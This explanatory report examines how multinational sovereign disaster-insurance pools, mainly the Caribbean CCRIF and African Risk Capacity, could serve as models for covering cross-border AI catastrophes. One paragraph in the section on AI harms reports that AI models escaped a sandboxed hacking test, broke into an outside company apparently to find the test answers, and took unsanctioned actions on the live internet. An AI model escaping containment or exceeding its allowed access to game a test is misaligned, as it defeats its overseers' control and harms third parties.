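# Multinational sovereign risk pools as models for international AI catastrophe cover

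## How states insure themselves together, and which AI harms are at issue

A sovereign risk pool is an insurer that several states set up to cover their governments against disasters. Each member government pays a premium, and when a hurricane, earthquake or drought passes a level agreed in advance, the pool sends the affected government cash, often within a couple of weeks. Such pools exist in the Caribbean and Central America, in Africa, in the Pacific and in Southeast Asia. These pools are small. By the end of 2016, twenty-six countries had joined the first three and were together paying about $57 million a year for $870 million of cover, according to the World Bank's *Sovereign Climate and Disaster Risk Pooling* (2017), a study for the G20 governments.

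As of December 2026, no international pool existed for catastrophes that AI systems cause or help to cause. Whether states could create one can only be judged from the older schemes and from published proposals.

### Why a government buys insurance

A large, solvent state can pay for most disasters afterward by taxing and borrowing, so it has little reason to pay an insurer's overhead and profit as well. Small and indebted states can't do this, and their main shortage is money in the first days after a disaster. If they arranged nothing in advance, they can appeal for aid, move money out of other programs, or borrow. Donors left almost half of the UN's humanitarian appeals unmet in 2015. Moving money requires agreement from the ministries that lose it, and borrowing is expensive for a government that already owes too much.

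The World Bank compared the options by speed, cost and size:

| Source of money | Months until it arrives | Cost per dollar of expected payout | Amount available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian aid | 1–6 | 0–1 | Uncertain |
| Moving money within the budget | 0–9 | 1–2 | Small |
| Emergency loans or bonds from abroad | 3–6 | 1–2 | Large |
| Reserves | 0–1 | 1–2 | Small |
| Credit line arranged in advance | 0–1 | 1–2 | Medium |
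| Parametric insurance (pays on a measurement) | 0–2 | 1.3 and up | Large |
| Catastrophe bonds and similar contracts | 1–6 | 1.5 and up | Large |
| Indemnity insurance (pays on proved loss) | 2–12 | 1.5 and up | Large |

A cost of 1.3 means the government pays $1.30 for each dollar it can expect to get back over the life of the policy. Insurance therefore loses the government money on average, and reserves are available faster. But reserves are small, and parametric insurance is the only option in the table that provides a large sum quickly.

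Delay also adds to the cost of a disaster. The World Bank found no consensus on how much, but estimated that a late response costs roughly two to five dollars for every dollar that would have been enough on time. If that is right, paying $1.30 for a dollar that arrives on time is a good deal. Vanuatu received almost $2 million from the Pacific pool seven days after Tropical Cyclone Pam struck in March 2015. The payout was eight times the government's own emergency provision, and some of it was used to fly nurses to the worst-hit areas.

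Insurance does not suit every risk a government faces. Suppose a $10 million flood happens every second year on average. The expected loss is $5 million a year, and a premium of 1.5 times that would be $7.5 million. Over two years, the government would pay $15 million in premiums and get back $10 million on average. It would do better to keep the money in a reserve fund.

The World Bank recommends layering, or matching each source of money to how often the loss occurs. Reserves pay for small, frequent losses. For larger ones, the government draws on a prearranged credit line. As of 2017, the World Bank's own version lent up to $500 million or 0.25 percent of GDP, whichever was lower, once the government declared an emergency. Insurance covers only rare, severe events, and mostly pays for the first weeks, because rebuilding takes years and the government has time to sell bonds to fund it.

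### The terms of a policy

*Indemnity insurance* pays according to the proven loss. Mexico's disaster fund worked this way for roads, schools and hospitals, with an independent third party assessing the damage.

*Parametric insurance* pays according to a pre-agreed measurement or model result, without an inspection of the damage. An island government might get $5 million if the wind at its main airport passes 200 kilometers an hour, even if no buildings are damaged. The *trigger* is the condition that releases the payout, here wind above 200 kilometers an hour.

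A single wind reading is a crude measure of damage, so many policies use a *modelled loss*, which a computer model estimates from an event's measurements and the assets or people exposed. The model might combine a storm's track and wind speeds with a database of buildings and estimate the damage at $80 million. The policy then pays based on that figure, even if the repairs end up costing more or less.

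How much it pays depends on three numbers in the contract. The *attachment point* is the loss above which the policy starts to pay, the *exhaustion point* is the loss at which it reaches its maximum, and the *ceding percentage* is the share of the loss between the two that it covers. Take an attachment point of $50 million, an exhaustion point of $150 million and a ceding percentage of 20 percent. A modelled loss of $80 million then produces

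20% × ($80 million − $50 million) = $6 million.

The most this policy can ever pay is 20 percent of $100 million, or $20 million, however bad the storm.

*Basis risk* is the risk that a parametric payout does not match the real loss, in either direction. A slow, wet storm might do $200 million of flood damage while a model based mainly on wind estimates the loss at $45 million, and the government gets nothing. Or the model might estimate $80 million after a storm that did little harm, and the government keeps a $6 million payout. Better data and models reduce basis risk, but every policy that pays on an index has some. Governments accept it because payment is fast and administration costs little. Parametric cover also reduces *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss, because a government that strengthens its hospitals does not lose its payout when they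 suffer less damage.

*Reinsurance* is insurance that an insurer or a pool buys against the claims it has to pay. For example, a pool might pay the first $30 million of a year's claims and a reinsurance company the next $100 million. A *catastrophe bond* raises the money from investors instead. They might put up $100 million and collect interest, but lose some or all of the principal to the insured party if an earthquake above magnitude 7.5 strikes a named area.

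### What a pool adds

Any government could in principle buy such a policy alone, but joining with others makes it cheaper, mainly because disasters seldom strike every member at once.

If ten islands each have a 2 percent chance in any year of needing a $100 million payout, and each prepares alone, they need access to $1 billion in total. If their disasters are independent, the chance that three or more will need a payout in the same year is less than 1 in 1,000, so a shared $200 million would almost always be enough. The saving disappears if one event can hit all ten, which is the obvious worry with AI.

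The members also build up joint reserves, so the pool can bear some losses itself instead of paying reinsurers to take all the risk. It buys reinsurance for the rest in bulk, and reinsurers find the combined portfolio more attractive than the risk of one small island. One office does the work that each finance ministry would otherwise have to staff. The members share risk models too, so a government that has never estimated its hurricane losses gets both an estimate and a price, which give its finance ministry a reason to care about building codes.

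Besides premiums, the pools relied on donors, who put up starting capital, paid for years of technical help and in some cases paid part of the premiums.

### Quick cash and compensation

The pools supply *quick cash for a government*, a limited sum that the treasury can spend on whatever is most urgent. Vanuatu's $2 million paid for nurses and relief. It did not reimburse families for their houses, nor was it meant to.

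*Compensation for victims*, by contrast, goes to the people and firms that suffered the harm, and the amount should depend on what each lost. Somebody has to receive claims, check proof, decide what caused the damage and settle who owes the money, which can take years. The interstate funds for nuclear accidents and oil spills provide this kind of compensation.

A scheme that is good at funding an emergency response quickly will tend to be bad at compensating for damage, and vice versa. A $6 million payout would cover only a small part of $80 million in damage, and a claims office would be too slow to send nurses the following week. A country might need both kinds of help after a large AI disaster, so a proposal for "an international AI fund" is incomplete until its backers say which kind the fund would provide.

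### The AI harms in question

Most AI harms don't require an international scheme. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the loss was 812 Canadian dollars, and the ordinary legal process dealt with it. The hard cases cross borders and cause losses larger than any single national program would pay.

One such case is a failure in a widely used model. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three providers account for more than 80 percent of business deployments. Suppose a faulty update or an attacker disables a model that banks, ports and hospitals in forty countries use for daily operations, and restoring service takes a week. No customer did anything wrong and no single loss need be huge, but all the losses occur at the same time.

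An AI system could also break into computer systems on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test with their safeguards off found an unknown flaw in their isolated test environment. They reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the test answers. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. None of that summer's escapes did substantial damage. In a catastrophic case, a system with the same skills would get into the control systems of several countries' power grids, either because a criminal sent it or because it escaped.

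In another scenario, someone uses a model's help to make and release a pathogen, and the disease spreads to countries with no connection to the model, its developer or the attacker. Anthropic has warned investors that its most capable models could give malicious actors useful help in pursuing dangerous weapons, and that its safeguards might fail. It might be hard to show that AI played any part, which is a problem for any payout trigger.

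Trout and colleagues think that AI catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. They think governments would have to provide most of the money for larger "societal-scale risks", such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack. They also sketch a scenario, rather than a forecast, in which a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage costs the United States several trillion dollars in output over five years because insurers withdraw and investment stops. They note that no institution can insure against human extinction.

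A national program might fail to reach these losses, partly because the developer may be foreign. Most states have no *frontier AI developer*, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, within their jurisdiction, so they have nobody to license, levy or easily sue. Contracts do not solve this problem. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. A foreign hospital that paid $40,000 in that period could recover at most $40,000, whatever the outage cost. Its patients are not party to the contract and might have to sue in another country. Victims in Europe are not much better placed, since the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 and they still rely mostly on national law.

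The victims may also be foreign. A legislature that uses taxpayers' money to cover AI losses will think first of its own insurers, companies and citizens, and could easily leave out everyone else. Every national program has a limit, and even a well-designed, properly funded one could face losses of ten times its fund in a single week.

### Where private cover stands in 2026

Private insurers are withdrawing from AI risk faster than they are taking it on. The fullest account is *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged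 use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover if the plaintiff merely mentions AI.

Insurers need not use an exclusion once it is approved, however. AIG secured one but said it had no current plans to apply it. Trade reporting from November 2026 suggests that other insurers are applying theirs. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most policyholders were unaware of them. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give underwriters the evidence to price AI risk, said much the same in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). She has an interest in the problem being real, but the filings support her account.

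Explicit AI cover is available, but specialist products top out at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly obtained up to $300 million in cover. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright dispute over books, which involved no catastrophe.

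Insurers offer so little cover because their business depends on collecting premiums from many customers whose losses are mostly unrelated. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers can't afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Insurers also can't see how customers use AI, and they have little loss history to price from. Trout and colleagues add that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) is in older policies that neither mention nor price it. Insurers may therefore already be exposed to catastrophe losses they haven't accounted for.

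Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning is weak evidence about how likely such an incident is, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to avoid lawsuits over omissions. It is better evidence about what insurers can cover, because Anthropic has tried to buy insurance.

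The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They observed that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to grow as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about everyday claims. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work in insurance, themselves think the industry could provide cover in the billions by 2030 if it cooperates on data and standards.

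But the cyber market is an awkward precedent for the extreme cases. In *Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes*, written for the Geneva Association, the global insurers' body, Schernberg (2026) found that after more than two decades of growth the market still lacks the private capacity to absorb the worst systemic attacks. She also judged business losses from pandemics uninsurable in the traditional sense. Those losses closely resemble the AI scenarios above. If AI insurance follows cyber's path exactly, it will become a working market that cannot cover the most extreme losses.

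This is the case for a *backstop*, a promise, usually by governments, to pay losses above what private insurers or funds can cover. Congress made such promises for nuclear power in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and Britain created Pool Re in 1993 after IRA bombs drove reinsurers out of its terrorism market. For AI, CSIS favors layers of cover modeled on nuclear insurance. Drawing on figures from Trout and colleagues, it describes about $500 million of private insurance, then an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions, then the federal government. This order gives companies a reason to be careful, because they lose their own money first.

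Schernberg compared fourteen public-private programs and found several in severe financial strain, including the heavily indebted US flood insurance program. She advises keeping the state as reinsurer of last resort, for losses that private markets cannot bear. CSIS concedes that the nuclear model transfers badly to AI in one respect. The United States has around a hundred commercial reactors, all at known addresses, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes.

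CSIS proposes its backstop to Congress, and each of the three precedents is one country's commitment to its own market. A state with no AI developers to charge and too small a treasury to back its own insurers would gain little from any of these arrangements.

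## The Caribbean pool and Hurricane Melissa

Caribbean governments had a similar problem with hurricanes in 2004. Their treasuries were too small to absorb a direct hit, and there was nobody they could charge for the damage. *Differential Fiscal Performances of Plausible Disaster Events* (Hochrainer-Stigler, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) puts the losses from Hurricane Ivan that year at close to 200 percent of annual GDP in both Grenada and the Cayman Islands. The heads of government of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), the regional bloc, then asked the World Bank to help them design a scheme to get cash to governments quickly after a disaster. The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF) opened in 2007 with sixteen member governments. It was the first pool to cover several countries against several hazards.

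### Ownership and separate portfolios

Much of the pool's first capital came from donors, who paid into a trust fund (World Bank, 2008). The donors were Canada, the European Union, Britain, France, Ireland, Bermuda, the Caribbean Development Bank and the World Bank. Japan paid for the design work, and the member governments paid entry fees.

CCRIF is a Cayman Islands company. A special-purpose trust holds its shares, so no government or donor owns it outright. It works much like a mutual insurer that exists for its policyholders. CARICOM nominates directors on behalf of the members, and the Caribbean Development Bank does so on behalf of the donors.

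Since 2014 CCRIF has been a segregated portfolio company, which is one company holding several legally separate pots of money, each with its own policies, premiums and capital. A claim on one pot gives no right to the money in another. CCRIF (2015), in a technical paper on its policies, described this as "total segregation of risk". CCRIF made the change when it wanted to sell new products and bring in Central American governments. Caribbean members had spent seven years building up reserves against their own disasters, and would have had little reason to let claims from an earthquake in Guatemala deplete them.

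Because the pots are separate, capital in the Caribbean pot can't help Panama. CCRIF gave up some of the saving from pooling to admit members with different risks. States that want to pool AI risks might face the same choice if those with large AI industries don't want to share a pot with those that have none.

*Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover Individual System Summary Updates* (2026), a factsheet on the pool, gives these figures for the policy year 2024/25, in millions of dollars:

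| Portfolio | Policies | Premiums | Most it could have to pay | Losses kept before reinsurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean hurricanes and earthquakes | 36 | 33.7 | 935 | 34 |
| Caribbean excess rainfall | 21 | 19.0 | 148.5 | 17 |
| Central America | 7 | 8.1 | 146.2 | 9 |
| Fisheries | 2 | 0.2 | 2.8 | none listed |
| Electric utilities | 3 | 0.6 | 27 | 2.5 |
| Water utilities | 3 | 0.7 | 8 | 0.5 |

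Members paid about 4 cents per dollar of hurricane and earthquake cover and about 13 cents per dollar of rainfall cover. The rainfall policies cost more because they pay out more often. In 2014/15, for example, members set them to start paying at a loss expected once in five years.

### From storm to payout

The 2015 technical paper sets out the calculation for a hurricane. CCRIF has since built its own models, but the sequence is the same:

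1. The US National Hurricane Center publishes the storm's track and strength. For an earthquake, the US Geological Survey supplies the magnitude, location and depth.
2. From these data, the model estimates wind speed and storm surge (seawater that the storm pushes ashore) across the country.
3. The model applies these to a map of assets. CCRIF divided each country into squares of about one kilometer and estimated the value of the assets in each. It had to work from economic data, satellite images and population figures, because records of individual sites were scarce.
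4. For each type of asset, a curve gives the cost of repair as a fraction of the cost of replacement at a given wind speed. If a square holds $10 million of government buildings and the curve gives 0.2, the modelled loss there is $2 million.
5. The model adds up the squares, and CCRIF compares the government's total modelled loss with the attachment point in its policy.

If the total is high enough, CCRIF promises to pay within 14 days. The measurements come from agencies that are neither claimant nor insurer, so only the model is left to dispute. Malawi and the African pool had such a dispute over a drought.

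The payout follows from the three numbers in the contract:

payout = ceding percentage × (the smaller of modelled loss and exhaustion point − attachment point)

Below the attachment point, the payout is zero. Take an attachment point of $100 million, an exhaustion point of $500 million and a ceding percentage of 20 percent:

| Modelled loss | Calculation | Payout | Payout as share of modelled loss |
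|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | below the attachment point | 0 | 0 |
| $300 million | 20% × (300 − 100) | $40 million | 13% |
| $500 million | 20% × (500 − 100) | $80 million | 16% |
| $2 billion | 20% × (500 − 100) | $80 million | 4% |

Even if the model is exactly right, this policy never pays more than 16 percent of the loss, and the share shrinks once the loss passes the exhaustion point. A government can pay a higher premium for a higher ceding percentage. It also chooses the attachment and exhaustion points, usually by how rare a loss it wants to insure. In 2014/15, members set attachment points for hurricanes at losses they expected once in 10 to 30 years, and exhaustion points at losses they expected once in 75 to 180 years. Each government's terms are not public, as Hochrainer-Stigler and colleagues note, so outsiders can't recompute a payout.

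Some contract terms are harsher than they first appear. CCRIF compares each storm with the attachment point separately, so under the example policy two storms causing losses of $90 million each would trigger no payout. But the maximum payout applies to the whole year, however many storms there are.

The hurricane policy also doesn't cover rain. A government that wants flood cover buys a separate rainfall policy, and one storm can trigger both. Under the 2015 version of the rainfall policy, an event counted only if rainfall over two or three days exceeded 75 millimeters across a set share of the country's grid squares, so rain that flooded a single valley might not have counted.

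CCRIF usually responds to gaps like these by adding a product or a measurement. It recently extended its fisheries cover to include waves at Barbados's request, because rough seas can wreck boats when no hurricane policy pays. Elizabeth Emmanuel, CCRIF's head of technical assistance, described the change in the Jamaica Gleaner's *CCRIF* (2026).

### The money behind the policies

By September 2026, CCRIF had 40 members. The 39 members in July were 19 Caribbean governments, four Central American ones, 15 electric and water utilities, and a tourist attraction (a turtle center in the Cayman Islands). Coverage limits had grown from $1.44 billion to $1.57 billion by June, according to Willard (2026), in *CCRIF grows parametric risk pool 9% to $1.57bn of coverage limits*, and reached $1.8 billion by September, according to Willard (2026), in *CCRIF lifts parametric risk pool coverage another 14.5%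 to $1.8bn*. Premiums in 2024/25, the latest year with a full breakdown, came to about $62 million.

The pool's reserves stood at $141 million on May 31, 2026, far short of $1.8 billion. The pool pays the first layer of each year's claims from its own money, up to $63 million in 2024/25, and reinsurers pay the next layer. Above the reinsurance, CCRIF would have owed up to about $859 million more if enough policies had paid their maximum, with only its remaining reserves to pay it from. By subtraction, reinsurers covered roughly $345 million.

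So if every member had suffered its worst insured disaster in the same year, CCRIF could not have paid. Its chief executive, Isaac Anthony, put the probability of default at below 0.1 percent in CCRIF's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). That is believable for hurricanes and earthquakes because modelers have a long record of both and simulate thousands of events to see how often members' losses coincide. CCRIF can promise many times what it holds because it has a decent estimate of that frequency, but nobody has a comparable estimate for AI catastrophes.

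Hurricane Beryl tested the layers in July 2024, triggering policies in five countries and territories. CCRIF paid seven members $84.5 million, including about $61 million on hurricane policies. The portfolio that sells hurricane policies kept only the first $34 million of the year's losses, which suggests reinsurers bore much of the rest. Grenada's government received $44 million. *Grenada renews CCRIF SPC parametric insurance policies for 25/26* (Gallin, 2025) reported that the country's next annual premium was about $1.83 million, so the payout equalled roughly 24 years of premiums at that rate.

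Payouts were much smaller in the early years. The first two, after an earthquake in November 2007, totaled less than $1 million. Haiti received $7.8 million after the earthquake of January 2010. By late 2015, CCRIF had made 13 payouts totaling $38 million. By July 2026 the total was $483 million, including $215 million for events since June 2024. In October 2026 CCRIF announced another $17.4 million for Panama after an earthquake (Evans, 2026, *CCRIF to pay US $17.4m to Panama after M7.7 quake*). Because the portfolios are segregated, the Central American portfolio and its reinsurers cover that claim, and the Caribbean members' reserves are untouched.

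CCRIF's own estimate, from 2015, is that pooling cut the price of cover by more than half compared with each government buying the same policy alone. CCRIF charges each member according to its own risk, so the saving comes from buying together and not from some members subsidizing others.

### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa came ashore in western Jamaica on October 28, 2025 as a Category 5 hurricane. Its winds peaked at 185 miles an hour, among the strongest on record in the Atlantic. *Assessment of the Effects and Impacts of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* (Bello, Hori and colleagues, 2026) reports 45 confirmed deaths and about 85,000 damaged or destroyed houses.

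Three days after landfall, CCRIF (2025) announced a payout of $70.8 million on Jamaica's hurricane policy, the largest single payout in its history. It sent the first $8 million on November 3. On November 6, CCRIF (2025) announced a further $21.1 million on the rainfall policy and said the remaining $62.8 million for the hurricane would arrive by November 13. That date is 16 days after landfall, but CCRIF (2026) said it had paid everything within its 14-day window, so the window may open a little after landfall. The payout was still fast, since the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) didn't publish their first damage estimate until November 19, when an insurer that needed proof of loss would barely have started on the claim.

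The storm also hit Haiti and the Bahamas, both members. CCRIF's list of payouts to July 2026 shows none for either country from Melissa.

The pool supplied only one layer of Jamaica's money. The government had set out a layered policy for disaster financing in 2022, as the IDB's *Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa* recounts, and by 2025 it had savings, credit lines, the CCRIF policies and a separate catastrophe bond. The World Bank had issued the bond for Jamaica in 2024. The IMF's *Jamaica Secures a Package of US$6.7 Billion Over Three Years* (2025) listed what became available:

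| Source | Amount | Type of money |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency fund and disaster reserve | $37 million | Savings |
| CCRIF policies | $91.9 million | Insurance |
| World Bank catastrophe bond | $150 million | Insurance |
| IDB credit line | $300 million | Loan |
| World Bank credit line | up to $84 million | Loan |

The total was about $662 million. Jamaica's prime minister gave a figure of up to $1.5 billion from savings, credit lines and insurance. The World Bank repeated his figure without a breakdown.

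The bond paid in full. An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, checked the storm's path and central pressure against the bond's terms, and the World Bank (2025) confirmed the $150 million payout on November 7. The money arrived on December 1, 34 days after landfall, which was slower than the pool's payout but still quick for a sum of that size.

The World Bank says these arrangements worked as intended. Its *When the storm hits, cash is not a constraint* (2026) notes that government debt in small states rises by an average of about 6 percent of GDP in the three years after a major disaster, and argues that Jamaica avoided having to borrow immediately. That is true only of new loans, because credit lines made up 58 percent of the $662 million, and money drawn from a credit line is debt even if the government arranged it years earlier. The World Bank also helped design the pool, issued the bond and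 provided one of the credit lines, so it is not a neutral judge. It concedes that the long-term effect on Jamaica's debt is still unknown.

Jamaica's public finances were also unusually strong before the storm. It had cut public debt from 147 percent of GDP in 2012 to 62.4 percent in 2024/25. A more indebted government with the same insurance policies would have received the same payouts, but might have had trouble getting the credit lines.

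The World Bank (2025) and the IDB first put the physical damage from Melissa at $8.8 billion, or 41 percent of Jamaica's 2024 GDP. The full assessment reached $12.23 billion, or 56.7 percent of GDP. Claire Bernard of the Planning Institute of Jamaica told the Jamaica Observer (2026) that the first estimate had mainly covered buildings and visible infrastructure and left out lost income and the cost of temporary repairs. The pool's $91.9 million payout was about 1 percent of the first estimate and 0.75 percent of the full assessment. All the emergency money came to about 5 percent of the full assessment.

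### The bond that did not pay for Beryl

Sixteen months earlier, the same bond had paid nothing for Hurricane Beryl. The storm passed just off Jamaica's south coast in July 2024, and the government declared the whole island a disaster area. CCRIF paid Jamaica $26.6 million, with $16.3 million for wind and surge and $10.3 million for rain.

The bond uses a hurricane's central pressure to measure its intensity, because the pressure falls as the storm strengthens. It divides Jamaica and the surrounding sea into 19 areas, each with its own pressure threshold. If the storm's center crosses an area with its pressure below the threshold, the bond pays at least 30 percent of its value, and more for a stronger storm. Beryl crossed six of the areas, according to the Insurance Journal (2024), but its pressure was not low enough in any of them, so the bond did not pay. Artemis, a trade publication, put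 Beryl's pressure near the coast at 959 millibars and rising, which means the storm was weakening. Melissa's pressure fell as low as 892 millibars at the storm's peak.

Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica’s World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) criticizes the bond. The organization monitors the World Bank and the IMF and is usually critical of both. It says hurricanes also damaged Jamaica in 2021 and 2022 without triggering an earlier bond. It quotes Sara Jane Ahmed and Jwala Rambarran, who argued in a report for a group of climate-vulnerable countries that rigid conditions protect investors and leave Jamaica exposed. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) reported that average returns on catastrophe bonds were about 15 percent at the time, after 20 percent in 2023.

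George Richardson of the World Bank's treasury replied that there is a trade-off, since a bond that pays more often is less attractive to investors. The numbers in World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) show what he meant. Jamaica renewed the cover in May 2026 and raised it from $150 million to $200 million, again for four hurricane seasons and with a grid of 19 areas. The bond has a 3.86 percent chance of paying something in a given year, and a 1.08 percent chance of paying in full. Expected losses to investors are 2.48 percent of the bond's value a year, and they receive a margin of 6.75 percent for bearing the risk. On $200 million:

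- expected payout to Jamaica: 2.48% × $200 million ≈ $5 million a year
- margin for investors: 6.75% × $200 million = $13.5 million a year

Jamaica therefore pays about $2.70 for each dollar it can expect to get back. The bond has only about a 15 percent chance of paying anything in its four seasons. Covering storms like Beryl at this markup would be a poor use of money, because Jamaica has cheaper layers of cover for them. In Artemis' *Jamaica’s disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*, Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection judged that Jamaica's other arrangements had given it enough funding.

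On this reading, the bond worked as Jamaica intended, because Jamaica bought it to cover the rarest and worst storms. The critics still have a point about basis risk. The bond's trigger used central pressure, which describes the eye of a hurricane, and a weakening eye that stays offshore can cause a lot of flooding on land. The pool paid $26.6 million for the same storm that earned nothing from the bond, because its policies measured wind, surge and rain where Jamaica has assets and so captured losses that the bond's trigger could not.

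Jamaica has now experienced both a full payout and no payout from its catastrophe bonds, and it has bought more cover. Donors funded the whole of the first bond in 2021, but Jamaica has paid the premiums itself since 2024. The number of investors rose from 15 to 25 for the 2026 bond, even though holders of the previous one had just lost their entire investment. The full payout did not deter investors, which matters for anyone who hopes to bring them into a new kind of catastrophe cover.

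### Early cash and the cost of rebuilding

Critics can fairly call three-quarters of one percent a tiny share. CCRIF says in its annual report that it "was not designed to cover all losses on the ground", and that its payouts are for the period before reconstruction money arrives. Emmanuel told delegates at a conference in Jamaica in September 2026 that parametric insurance is "not a silver bullet" and that in many cases it is there to buy time.

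The national total is also the wrong yardstick for a policy that insures a government. Households and businesses bore 80 percent of Melissa's cost. Converting the assessment's figures for the public sector at its own exchange rate gives a fairer set of comparisons:

| Measure of Melissa's cost | Amount | Pool's payouts as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, public and private | $12.23 billion | 0.75% |
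| Public sector, including environmental harm | $2.49 billion | 3.7% |
| Public sector, without environmental harm | about $1.2 billion | about 8% |
| Extra public spending caused by the storm | $633 million | about 15% |
| Physical damage to public assets | $594 million | about 15% |

The CCRIF payout covered fifteen percent of the government's extra spending, and most of it arrived within about two weeks. That was useful, but Jamaica could rely on it only because it had other layers of finance. A government with only a CCRIF policy would have run out of money early.

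There is some outside evidence that the payouts help. Hochrainer-Stigler and colleagues compared quarterly budget data from Caribbean and Central American governments with hurricane damage and CCRIF payouts. They found indications that insurance eases some of the strain on public finances in the short term, which is about as much as the pool promises. They also report that every government that received a payout was grateful for it, but this is weak evidence, since almost any government would be grateful for millions of dollars. Renewals are stronger evidence because members have to pay for them, and every member renewed in 2025.

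The same researchers simulated other plausible paths for the hurricanes of 2016 and 2017. Many of the alternatives were worse, with more damage, more countries hit or more storms in a row. In years like those, small payouts would matter most to members and the pool would be under the most pressure, particularly if Jamaica, which accounts for a large share of its risk, were hit.

Rebuilding depends on money from other sources. In December 2025, five international lenders announced a package of up to $6.7 billion over three years. It included the $662 million of emergency money and a hoped-for $2.4 billion of private investment. The remaining $3.6 billion or so was new financing for the government, largely loans. The government also expected a budget deficit of 3.5 percent of GDP in 2025/26, instead of the balanced budget it had planned.

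Some of the pool's money reached individuals because officials chose to spend it on them. Emmanuel gave the example of market stalls, run mostly by women, that CCRIF money helped reopen on the border of two of the worst-hit parishes.

Some public services had no cover either. The World Bank's 2026 account recommends more insurance for Jamaica's utilities, airports and other infrastructure. CCRIF already sells electricity companies policies for their poles and lines, which ordinary insurers often exclude or cover only at unaffordable prices. Grenada's electricity company had such a policy when Beryl struck and received $9.3 million. Jamaica's was not among the four electricity companies on CCRIF's membership list in November 2025, and Melissa did about $240 million of damage to the country's power system.

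## The African pool and the disputed drought in Malawi

African governments set up their own pool mainly to insure against drought, which is harder to measure than the hurricanes and earthquakes the Caribbean pool covers. Public agencies quickly publish a hurricane's track and an earthquake's magnitude. A drought builds up over months, and the harm depends on what farmers planted, when they planted it and how much food they had left from the year before, so the African pool's model has to estimate more than the Caribbean one does. In 2016 the model missed most of a national emergency in Malawi, and the pool had to decide whether to pay anyway.

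### A treaty agency and an insurance company

African Risk Capacity (ARC) consists of two bodies. Governments created ARC Agency by treaty in November 2012 as a specialized agency of the African Union. Its member states meet as a Conference of the Parties to set the rules, and a Governing Board applies them. The agency trains officials, works with them on disaster plans and decides which states may buy insurance. ARC Ltd is a company in Bermuda that sells the policies, holds the capital and buys reinsurance. It is a mutual insurer, so its members are the governments that buy policies, along with Britain and Germany, which put up the capital.

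That capital came as 20-year interest-free loans of about $95 million, according to the Insurance Journal. ARC has to repay it, whereas the Caribbean pool's donors paid into a trust fund. The difference later affected how much reinsurance ARC bought.

Thirty-two states had signed the treaty by September 2017, according to African Risk Capacity's *Lessons Learned* (2017). Signing does not insure a state, and only eight of the signatories had bought a policy by then.

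### Spending plans as a condition of cover

A government may buy a policy only if the agency has given it a Certificate of Good Standing. African Risk Capacity's *Criteria for Granting Certificates of Good Standing* (2016) sets five conditions. The state must have signed the treaty, adapted the drought model to its own circumstances and won approval for a plan to spend any payout. It must also be up to date with its fees to the agency and have followed its plan for any earlier payout.

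The plan comes in two stages. Before buying cover, the government submits an Operations Plan listing what it might do with the money, such as handing out food or cash. A review panel examines the plan, and the Board can approve all or part of it. The government may spend a payout only on the approved parts. Once a drought payout looks likely, the government submits a more detailed Final Implementation Plan for that season, and the insurer releases no money until ARC approves it. A government that breaks the rules can lose its certificate, and any payout it is owed then goes into an escrow account.

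The Caribbean pool lets treasuries spend payouts as they see fit. ARC gives up some of that freedom, and probably some speed, to make early help for hungry people more likely. Its founders had an economic argument for this. A 2013 cost-benefit study estimated that a severe drought costs a poor household $1,294 in lost income and assets if help comes late, because the family sells animals and cuts back on food. It also found that each dollar put into ARC could bring poor households up to $1.90 more in benefits than the usual late aid, if plans were good and payouts early.

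*Five Years of Regional Risk Pooling* (Kramer, Rusconi and Glauber, 2020) checked that estimate against ARC's record and found a smaller benefit. The $1.90 assumed that governments would send the money through well-targeted welfare programs, but most had planned to use it for food aid. Between 45 and 78 percent of the money was set to reach households as benefits. The UN's World Food Programme, which had designed ARC, paid for the study on ARC's behalf, which makes the less flattering findings somewhat more credible.

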